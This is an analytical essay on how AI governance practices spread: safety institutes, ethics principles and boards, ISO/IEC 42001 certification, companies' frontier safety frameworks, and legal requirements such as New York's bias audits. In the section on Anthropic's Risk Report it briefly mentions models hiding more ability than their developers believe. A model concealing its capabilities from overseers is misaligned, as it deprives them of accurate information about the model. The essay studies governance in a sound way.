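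The institutes' names were more alike than their structures. Singapore gave the role to an existing university research centre, the American institute belonged to the federal standards agency, and Britain built a new organization inside a ministry. This fits what Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge found in British public bodies.

The two founding countries soon renamed their institutes. In February 2025 Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and presented the change as a break with excessive regulation. By October 2026 FedScoop was referring to a "CAISSI", which suggests that the American body has changed its name again.

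Both institutes continued to test advanced models for security risks after 2025. The word "safety" in their names had helped them look legitimate to the governments that met at Bletchley Park, but it became a liability once politicians associated it with regulation and censorship. Renaming the institutes was easy, whereas closing them would have meant losing staff whom security officials still wanted. In Britain, the institute's public remit also narrowed when its name changed.

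## How professionals, consultants and certificates spread AI governance

Professionals bring their methods to new employers, and consultants and standards bodies can then spread those methods much further. Suppose a data scientist at a bank designs a template for recording what each model is for and where it tends to fail. Two years later, the data scientist moves to an insurer and introduces the same template there. A consultancy working for the insurer sells the template to six other clients, and one of the consultancy's partners joins a committee writing an industry standard. Once the template is in the standard, auditors expect to see it everywhere and universities teach it.

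This normative pressure differs from imitation because none of the six clients needs to know what the bank did. DiMaggio and Powell thought that similar degrees and professional networks lead people to see the same problems and choose the same solutions wherever they work. The template may well be good, and the data scientist may have seen it prevent mistakes at the bank, but the clients get it without the bank's results.

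### Ethics principles and ethics boards

Lists of ethical principles spread first. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of AI ethics principles and guidelines, 88% of which appeared after 2016. Companies issued 19 of them, government agencies issued 18, and the rest came from universities, professional associations and others. The consultancies PwC and Accenture each issued one. More than a third came from the United States or Britain, and none came from an individual African or South American country.

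Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice or fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. The documents also agreed less than they appear to, because each heading covered many ideas. Calls for explainable algorithms and for public disclosure both counted as transparency, and justice included everything from unbiased data to a right of appeal.

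Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. Some called for developers to disclose source code, and others called for disclosure of a system's limitations. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Few documents defined responsibility, and they differed on whether it lay with developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Some principles could also conflict, since removing bias may require more data about people than protecting their privacy allows.

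Shared training probably explains some of the agreement. Four of the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues identified (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice) have been the standard principles of medical ethics since Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set them out in a 1979 textbook. An author trained in ethics would think of them without copying a competitor. Organizations that wanted approval would also agree in vague terms, because a company can endorse fairness without committing to much as long as nobody has defined it. But the terms may also be vague because a young profession agrees on its subjects before it agrees on its methods. Jobin and colleagues studied documents and not the organizations behind them, so their findings fit all of these explanations.

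Some companies also set up ethics boards, with mixed results. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI, then dissolved it about a week later after thousands of employees objected to one of its members. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, followed its board's advice in 2019 not to put face recognition on the cameras. In 2022 most of the board opposed a trial of drones armed with Tasers, but Axon announced plans for such drones anyway. Nine of the twelve members resigned, and the company paused the project.

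Axon's board had no power to stop a product. But its members had careers and reputations outside the company, so they could resign without ending their careers, and their resignations embarrassed Axon. Employees who work on ethics are in a weaker position. In early 2023 Microsoft laid off a team that had helped product designers apply its AI principles. It kept the office that writes its responsible AI rules, and said it had been adding people to responsible AI work in its product teams.

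### How ethics staff won and lost influence

Two interview studies examined what such employees could achieve. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people in the United States who had worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, which ranged in size from a few hundred employees to hundreds of thousands.

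Of the 25 people in Ali and colleagues' study, 24 had graduate degrees, and several had worked for more than one technology company. This fits the idea that similarly trained people carry practices between employers. However, the researchers found some of them through referrals and LinkedIn's recommendations, which tend to lead to similar people anyway.

The staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed didn't simply apply what universities had taught them. Many found academic work on fairness unusable because much of it assumes that a company knows its users' race or gender. One team at a social media company lacked this information, so it devised its own measure of how much the service varied from one user to another, hoping that reducing overall variation would also reduce differences between groups.

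In both studies, ethics staff could often identify problems but could seldom decide what to do about them. Product managers controlled the schedule and much of the budget, and companies judged them on launches, revenue and user numbers, which did not reflect harms prevented. When staff introduced engineers to tools for measuring fairness, some engineers asked whether they needed to score 80% or 85%, and often nobody had a clear answer. Frequent reorganizations also broke up working relationships, and one intern had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues separately contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of an AI ethics team at their company.

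Legal risk gave ethics staff the most influence. One told Ahlawat and colleagues that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any number of unhappy executives. Others presented ethical problems as product defects. An interviewee in the study by Ali and colleagues rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them build something better. Ethics staff also gained influence during crises. During elections or after bad publicity, product teams let them impose fixes that the teams would normally have resisted. One engineer's emergency tool for distinguishing kinds of sensitive content led to a broader project.

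These tactics sometimes closed the gap between policy and practice. Even when a company published a principle without giving anyone the authority to apply it, an employee who knew the right manager could get a product changed. But this depended on personal connections, so one team might fix a problem that another ignored, and progress could end when the employee left. One interviewee who had started a company's AI ethics work quit over the stress of being the person who would have to blow the whistle, with no protection. Several people whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were laid off.

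Some companies reduced this dependence on individuals by requiring an ethics review before release, alongside existing privacy and security reviews. The ethics reviews gave staff more bargaining power, but not the final decision. A scientist at a company with well-defined release procedures joined a major project three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

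Both studies rely mainly on what ethics staff said about their work. A product manager might have had good reasons to refuse some of their requests, for example if a fix would have made the product worse for most users. Confidentiality agreements also kept many people from taking part in the study by Ali and colleagues. Neither study measured whether products did less harm after staff intervened. The accounts are more convincing about who had authority, because the two studies' findings match on this point and the staff had little reason to understate their influence.

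### From principles to a checklist

In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide requested by Congress and written with contributions from more than 240 organizations. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern (assign responsibility and set policy), map (work out where a system will operate and whom it could harm), measure (test and track the risks), and manage (decide which risks to deal with first and act on them).

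The framework gives people in different organizations a common vocabulary, which the ethics principles had failed to do. But each organization still decides how much risk to accept, and NIST does not certify anyone for following the framework. NIST also published it before evaluating whether it makes AI systems more trustworthy. An organization that adopted it in 2023 was therefore relying on the judgement of many experts and on experience with older kinds of risk management, without any results from the framework itself.

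Organizations can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organization controls its use of AI. It has the same structure as other ISO management standards, such as the one for information security. DQS, a certification company, describes ten main clauses and an annex of controls specific to AI. Organizations assess their risks, choose the controls that apply, explain any they leave out, audit themselves and correct the problems they find. According to AI CERTs, certificates usually last three years, with a follow-up audit every year.

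The table applies this to the insurer that promised to review every AI system once a year.

| What a client might ask about the insurer | What a certification auditor checks |
|---|---|
| Does it have an AI policy, and people responsible for it? | Yes |
| Does it assess how its claims system could harm customers? | Yes, usually from a sample of its assessments |
| Does it carry out the reviews it promised? | Yes, from records and interviews |
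| Does it measure whether it meets its goals? | Yes, but the insurer chooses most of the goals |
| How often does the system wrongly refuse a claim? | No, though the auditor may ask whether the insurer measures this |
| Does it manage its other AI systems equally well? | Only for systems that the certificate covers |

A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence against a policy-practice gap, at least in the parts of the business the auditor visited. The goals the insurer chose determine whether the audit can also reveal a means-ends gap. It won't if the only goal is to complete reviews on time. But if the goal is to halve wrongful refusals, the auditor will expect the insurer to count them and respond to the numbers, which may well improve the system.

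Companies also choose which of their AI services to certify. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced in November 2024 that it had certification for four, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and Textract, which reads documents. It passed its first follow-up audit a year later with no findings. The four did not include Rekognition, the image analysis service that researchers had criticized for misjudging the gender of darker-skinned women. A company may have good reasons to start with a few services, but a customer who knows only that AWS is certified could assume the certificate covers all of them.

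### How many organizations have a certificate

Certification is still rare. *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release by the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group, reports fewer than 400 certified organizations worldwide. It gives no source, and the company had just been certified itself, so a low number makes its own certificate look more impressive. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be far below the 96,709 information security certificates reported in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page by Estonia's standards body, EVS, reports that one in five EU enterprises used AI in 2025, so almost all organizations that use AI do so without a certificate.

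The annual ISO survey included the AI standard for the first time in its 2025 edition, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026). This will make growth easier to track, although the survey's counts can be misleading. GlobalSTD shows a 76% increase in quality management certificates between 2023 and 2024, but that standard is decades old, so much of the increase probably reflects more complete reporting.

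Many early holders advertise that they were first. AWS called itself the first major cloud provider with the certificate, and KPMG International (2025) called itself the first among the Big Four accounting firms' international entities. *Clayton Utz secures ISO 42001 AI management certification in Australian first* (So, 2026) reports a similar claim for a law firm. These organizations want to stand out, which fits signalling better than a search for legitimacy. A certificate can work as a signal because a company with poor records has to do more work to pass the audit. As more companies get certified, the certificate will distinguish them less, and clients may begin to ask why a supplier doesn't have one.

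That may already be happening in some markets. AI CERTs, which sells AI training and certification, says cloud customers now ask new suppliers for proof of compliance. Aventra Group promises its certificate will let clients skip reviews that take months. If clients accept this, they will save money by not repeating checks, as US agencies do when they reuse a security review. But they will also stop checking things the certificate doesn't cover, such as how well the product works on their own data.

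There has been little time to learn whether certification improves AI systems, because even the earliest certificates have not completed their three-year term. Older standards suggest that it could take a long time to find out. ISO's environmental standard is thirty years old, and EVS's *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026) presents a preliminary correlation as the first clear evidence that the standard lowers emissions relative to national output.

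### Who earns money from certification

Consultancies earn money by preparing organizations for certification, and certification companies earn money by auditing them. In the press release announcing its certificate, the Singapore software company Cedars Digital (2026) named Deloitte as its adviser and SGS as its certifier, and representatives of both praised the standard. International rules forbid certifiers from auditing management systems they have recently advised on. Separating the two roles therefore protects the audit's independence, but both companies earn more if clients believe the standard is worth having.

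A KPMG brochure (2025) advertises a wider package that combines the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001, checks on clients' models and KPMG's own Trusted AI framework. A standard package makes clients more alike, but it isn't necessarily bad for them, because a consultant who has set up fifty AI inventories will make fewer mistakes than a company setting up its first. The checks on models could also reveal errors that an audit of the management system would miss.

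These companies acknowledge the standard's limits. KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025), a sales leaflet, says that the standard does not replace laws or regulations, and DQS says that it does not by itself bring compliance with the EU's AI Act. Certifiers have also accepted some supervision by national accreditation bodies, which assess their competence and impartiality, as Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* explains. ISO (2025) published a separate standard for organizations that audit AI management systems in July 2025, eight months after AWS announced its certificate, so early certifiers had to work under the general rules for management-system audits.

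All this supervision concerns whether auditors apply the standard correctly. An accreditation body can withdraw its approval from a careless auditor, but it does not examine whether careful audits lead to safer AI. Consultancies, certifiers and certified companies would all lose something if studies showed that they do not, so clients, regulators or academic researchers will probably have to pay for those studies.

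### What professionals contribute

Charley Johnson, who writes the newsletter Untangled, thinks the responsible AI field has too much legitimacy. In *The Responsible AI Cage*, Johnson argues that organizations publish principles and appoint boards to show that they take AI seriously, and that the field treats as naive anyone who asks whether to use AI at all. If every organization adopts the same arrangements, Johnson adds, there is nothing to compare them with when they fail. Johnson calls some of the evidence anecdotal, and also sells courses on responsible AI.

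The interviews support only part of this. Several people told Ali and colleagues about a case in which the right solution was not to use AI for a feature, so at least some professionals do ask whether AI should be used, a question Johnson thinks the field has closed off. But they lacked the authority to act on the answer. Johnson's point about comparison is stronger, and it applies especially to a single international standard. If half of all insurers used one method of reviewing AI systems and half used another, researchers could compare their wrongful refusals.

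Some of what professionals know has also held up when tested. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured how often three companies' software misjudged a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate was as high as 35% for darker-skinned women and below 1% for lighter-skinned men. In a retest later that year, all three companies had reduced their errors for darker-skinned women, one of them from 21% to under 2%. Two companies left out of the first test, including Amazon, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. Bad publicity probably pushed the three companies to act, but they could not have fixed the problem without measuring each group separately. Ethics staff have since brought this method to many other companies.

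The evidence for professional methods varies widely. Measuring errors by group has shown results where the errors are easy to count. Impact assessments, ethics boards and management systems have much less evidence behind them, yet consultants can sell them in the same package and auditors can check them with the same confidence. Certifiers could help identify the useful parts by publishing anonymous records of which controls have uncovered problems and which never have. The committee responsible for ISO/IEC 42001 could use these records when it next revises the standard.

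## How one company's safety policy became the industry's form

When AI developers began writing policies for catastrophic risks, they had no ISO standard to follow, and many modelled their policies on a competitor's. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies, including some in Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, had frontier safety frameworks with much the same outline.

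Anthropic's policy consisted mainly of conditional promises. If a model gained one of the dangerous capabilities listed in the policy, Anthropic would have to put a stricter set of safeguards in place before continuing, and would pause if it couldn't. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described the second and third levels in detail but left later ones largely undefined, because the models that would need them were several generations away.

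Other companies could easily adopt this if-then form. Developers who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. The promises also require little of a company whose models are far behind, since those models may never meet the conditions that trigger them. Outsiders therefore learn little about a developer from knowing only that it has a framework.

### From one policy to twelve

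| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
| June and July 2024 | Naver and Magic publish theirs |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and Cohere publish theirs, and xAI publishes a draft |
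| August 2025 | xAI publishes its final version |
| December 2025 | Twelve companies, now including Nvidia, have a framework |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its policy as version 3.0 |

The idea for these safety policies came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the idea to 2023, the year Anthropic first tried it. METR has compared the companies' policies since August 2024, quoting their wording under nine headings, so a lawyer drafting a new policy could see in one place how earlier companies had written each part. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published its own description of what the policies contain.

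Governments then began to expect such policies. Before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, including how they would scale up their models responsibly. In Seoul six months later, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them, and hold back any model they couldn't make safe enough. These promises were close to what Anthropic had already published. Four more companies signed later.

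The companies had agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and at least five did so that month. The deadline seems to have mattered more than copying, since companies that were only copying each other would probably have published over a longer period. But the pressure was mild, because the pledge carried no penalty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had still not published a framework, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published.

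### The race to the top

Anthropic wanted its competitors to copy its safety policy. In February 2026 it said that one aim of the original policy was a "race to the top", in which developers would compete to improve their safeguards instead of weakening them to move faster (Anthropic, 2026). Its page of policy updates also has a statement from October 2024 that its goal had been to offer an example for others (Anthropic, 2026). That earlier statement makes it less likely that Anthropic was describing a lucky outcome as a plan.

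Anthropic also hoped the policy would push its own staff to finish safeguards before a launch. It expected that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), explains how the race is supposed to work. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Amodei writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

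In this account, Anthropic deliberately uses other companies' wish for legitimacy. A rival adopts the practice to avoid losing recruits, whether or not it has evidence that the practice works. If the practice is good, everyone benefits. But recruits can reward only what they can see, and they can't check whether a company's tests would catch a dangerous model as easily as they can read its published policy. Rivals therefore have more reason to match the policy than the tests.

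The evidence that Anthropic's policy led other companies to adopt theirs is weaker than it looks from the dates alone. Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. But only about five weeks after Anthropic's policy appeared, OpenAI announced that it was working on one, and it may have started earlier. METR and the British government were also promoting the idea to several developers at once, which could have produced the same sequence without imitation.

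A harder objection is that Anthropic speeds up the whole field when it is ahead. Amodei acknowledges this, though he also says that being ahead gives the company more influence. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, some of whom argue that it has pushed the industry closer to using AI to build ever more capable AI. If they are right, Anthropic may have spread better policies while leaving everyone less time to carry them out.

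### What the later companies copied

METR divides the frameworks into nine elements. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) include all nine. Most companies also name biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research as the main dangers.

METR checked whether each element was present. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI tried to measure how much each company had promised. They scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency across companies.

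Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. The criteria come from industries with decades of practice, so low scores are unsurprising, and comparing the companies with each other is more revealing. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The table compares METR's counts with Stelling and colleagues' findings on related points.

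| Element | Companies that include it | How much they promise |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | Combining every company's best provisions would score 40% |
| Security for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model | 11 | Combining every company's best provisions would score 74% |
| Accountability | 12 | Eight companies score zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven for internal audit |
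| Capability thresholds | 9 | No company reaches 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders can check |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Most companies use wording such as "may consider" for a pause |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 | Two companies weakened promises in revisions without clearly justifying the changes |

Far more companies adopted the outline than the strong promises. The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% but the best provisions combined would have scored 75%. Companies could have borrowed these arrangements from banks and nuclear operators, which have long had risk officers, audits and board committees. For risk analysis, even the best provisions would have scored only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt good governance practices that already exist, while good methods of analysing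 AI risk may still need to be invented.

Many of the missing governance provisions would let someone challenge or overrule the chief executive. Only OpenAI and Naver scored highly for giving a board committee that kind of authority over risk. A company can add an accountability section without giving up any control, and a reader checking that the framework has all the usual parts will see little difference.

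These scores rate documents, so a company whose lawyers limit what it promises may manage risk better than its framework suggests, and other companies may manage it worse. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the five with the most capable models. The leaders may be able to learn from those companies, or those companies may write ambitious promises because they don't expect to have to keep them soon. SaferAI also contributed to G42's framework, which finished third with 24%, and its rankings differ from those of assessors who looked beyond the frameworks. One of them, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% overall, while SaferAI gave it 21%.

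### Promises that depend on competitors

Companies that chose similar thresholds don't always measure risk against the same baseline. OpenAI and Microsoft both set a threshold at a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic scientific training create a known biological threat. OpenAI compares that help with the tools available in 2021. Meta sets its threshold at a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a competitor had already released a model that gives this kind of help, a second model with the same ability would still cross OpenAI's threshold, but it might not cross Meta's, because attackers could use the first one.

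Other companies have tied their standards to their rivals' behaviour. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, lets the company justify releasing a model partly on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Before 2026, Anthropic's policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI has had a similar provision since April 2025.

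Comparing a model's risk with the risk already on the market makes sense because, if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, holding back one model protects nobody. The Frontier Model Forum has also warned that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. But small increases can add up. If developers take turns releasing models, and each may add up to 5% to the risk already on the market, the permitted risk more than doubles after fifteen releases, even though every release follows the rule. One careless company can also lower the standard for every developer that uses it as a comparison.

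By the end of 2025, some companies had weakened their promises. In its February draft, xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. It also removed specific capability thresholds after Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. In the second version of its framework, Google DeepMind used a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace of progress as an example of its threshold for automated AI research. The third version refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. However, that version also added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers.

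Anthropic had loosened some of its promises too. In October 2024, after finishing one round of full evaluations three days late, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had encouraged rushed testing. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third safety level, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that such theft mattered little to the dangers the level addressed. Each change may have been sensible, but companies have more reason to revise a promise once it becomes hard to keep.

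### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the best-known promise in its safety policy, which it had described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In practice, this implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and much of what had been a promise is now a recommendation.

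Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear. Such studies also take so long that more capable models are available by the time the work is finished. Anthropic had hoped to persuade others to act when models reached the thresholds, but it could not do so without clear evidence.

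Governments had also moved more slowly than the company expected, and it doubted that it could meet its highest standards alone. The think tank RAND considers the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model "currently not possible".

Anthropic's main argument, however, was that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do research on the best models. This argument has some force, but it depends on how far behind the paused company would fall and how much its research on leading models reduces risk. Almost any developer could also use it to justify continuing.

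The table is based on an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which lists what the company will do in response to its competitors. The first two rows apply only to models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that bring a comparably dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
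| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has a similar model and weak safeguards | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

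The appendix has no entry for the case in the last row, even though that situation led Anthropic to rewrite the policy and Anthropic considers it likely enough to prepare for. The second promise also lapses if a single competitor falls short. The third promise is more encouraging because it lets comparison between companies raise standards as well as lower them.

Anthropic has replaced the pause with a promise to explain its decisions. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some that it uses only internally. If it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that competitors pose similar risks, it has to explain that comparison. If the comparison is a major part of the justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, have to approve the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight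 claims for why a misaligned model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and lists ways the analysis could be wrong, such as models hiding more ability than the company believes.

Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals and reports whether it has met them. It sets the goals and judges most of them itself. One goal was to find at least as many weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters as outside participants in its bug bounty programmes could. Anthropic met that goal in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

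### What reviewers made of the change

Researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, at first reacted badly to version 3.0 but later viewed it more favourably. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise was never unconditional, because a clause let Anthropic lower its high standard if rivals did less. Anthropic now starts from a lower standard and will raise it if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. It kept all the safeguards already in place.

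They also think honesty is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. A company that can report a high risk without having to stop may report it more candidly.

They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also regret losing the pause as a warning to others. A developer that stopped work would give up so much that governments would have reason to take its concerns seriously, whereas any developer can publish a worrying report with little sacrifice. They wanted Anthropic to make more unconditional promises, such as minimum spending on its safety goals, and to push harder for regulation if it believes that only collective action will work.

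Other critics object less to the new policy than to how Anthropic presented the old one. Many people had understood the pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Some of them now doubt its other promises. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic left a misleading impression, though they largely accept its reasons for the change.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, mostly in small ways. In April it made explicit that it could still choose to pause, and it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. In July it required itself to disclose where it removes material from a report's public version, which its previous report had already done. It also stopped promising the full text to all regular staff and will now give it to at least 200 employees.

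In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how well it follows human intentions and values). In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks substantial when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help improve later ones, although Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days.

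This weakens the argument that Anthropic would never slow down without a binding promise. But the company chose the length of the delay and will decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough. Its shares rose about 7% after the announcement, Nolan reports, so investors did not obviously punish it for waiting. Days before the company's stock market debut that month, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

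Williams and Freund also feared that competitors would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything like the Risk Reports. xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their promises before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so developers were willing to do this without Anthropic's example. Because those changes came first, they aren't evidence for or against Williams and Freund's prediction.

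### Shared problems and shared expectations

The frameworks might look alike simply because developers face the same problem. Their models gain similar abilities from similar training and could help the same attackers, so separate teams might well have focused on the same dangers and chosen the same general response. But these teams were not very separate, since former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and anyone writing a framework could consult METR's comparison.

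Cohere's framework shows how hard it is to tell the motives apart. Cohere sells AI to businesses, and its framework deals mostly with problems such as malware and illegal discrimination. It left out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considered the research on them immature. That suggests the company considered its own products rather than just copying the list. But a company that doubts the evidence for several catastrophic risks also has less technical reason to write a document for managing them. Cohere had another reason to publish one, because it had signed the Seoul pledge.

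More expensive measures are better evidence of shared technical reasoning. Anthropic reports that some other companies have added filters like its own to block requests for help with biological weapons. These filters cost money to run and can block harmless requests, so a company that only wanted to look responsible would have reason to avoid them. The leading models also share the abilities that create this danger.

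Legitimacy better explains why so many companies published frameworks at the same time, and why those frameworks share an outline but few of the strongest promises. Under either explanation, companies could have adopted frameworks without knowing that they work. In 2023 and 2024, the companies that followed Anthropic could read its policy, but they had almost no results to learn from because Anthropic had not yet had to apply its third level of safeguards.

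Anthropic has now reported that its thresholds were harder to use than it expected, so companies that adopted thresholds expecting them to work should be reconsidering them. But keeping them will reveal little about a company's motives, because California and the EU now expect large developers to describe such thresholds. Spending on testing may reveal more. A developer that relies on its thresholds has reason to pay for long laboratory trials to check whether a model has crossed one, while a developer that only needs a framework can keep the wording and skip the trials.

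## What happens when the law requires a safety practice

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework. Anthropic first published one voluntarily in 2023. Developers that publish one now are responding to coercive pressure, but the legislators who wrote the requirement took much of its content from the companies it regulates.

### How employers shaped discrimination law

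In the early 1990s, Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, began to explain how this happens by studying American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave employers little idea of how to comply. Many appointed equal-opportunity officers, wrote anti-discrimination policies and set up grievance procedures. Personnel managers recommended grievance procedures as protection against lawsuits well before courts had said the procedures would protect employers.

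As these measures spread, people came to expect law-abiding employers to have them. Employers' lawyers cited them in court, and judges began to accept them as evidence of fair treatment, which gave other employers a legal reason to adopt them. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the organizations a law regulates help determine what that law means. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer sued over harassment by a supervisor could sometimes defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure.

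In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They looked for cases where judges inferred fair treatment from the existence of a policy or procedure, with little analysis of whether it worked. Judges did this more often over time, and were most likely to do it when the person suing had little power or when the case depended on something the judge could not observe.

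The procedures may still have helped. A grievance officer might settle many complaints that never reach a court and so never appear in court opinions. But a judge who didn't ask whether a procedure worked couldn't distinguish effective procedures from ineffective ones, so employers had less reason to pay for effective ones.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to New York City employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Each year, employers must have an independent auditor compare how a tool treats people of different sexes and races, and they must publish a summary of the results. They must also tell applicants that they use the tool.

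The audit's main result is the impact ratio. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass the screening, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for employers' audit reports and notices to applicants in late 2023, as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit report and 13 a notice.

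Wright and colleagues could not say that this was mass disobedience, though it looks like it, because employers decide for themselves whether they are covered and don't have to tell anyone if they decide they aren't. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore rank applicants with the same software, and only one would be covered if the other gave interviews slightly more weight than the software's output.

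An employer that has published no audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, might be waiting for an auditor, or might be hiding an audit it has already paid for. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. When the researchers contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

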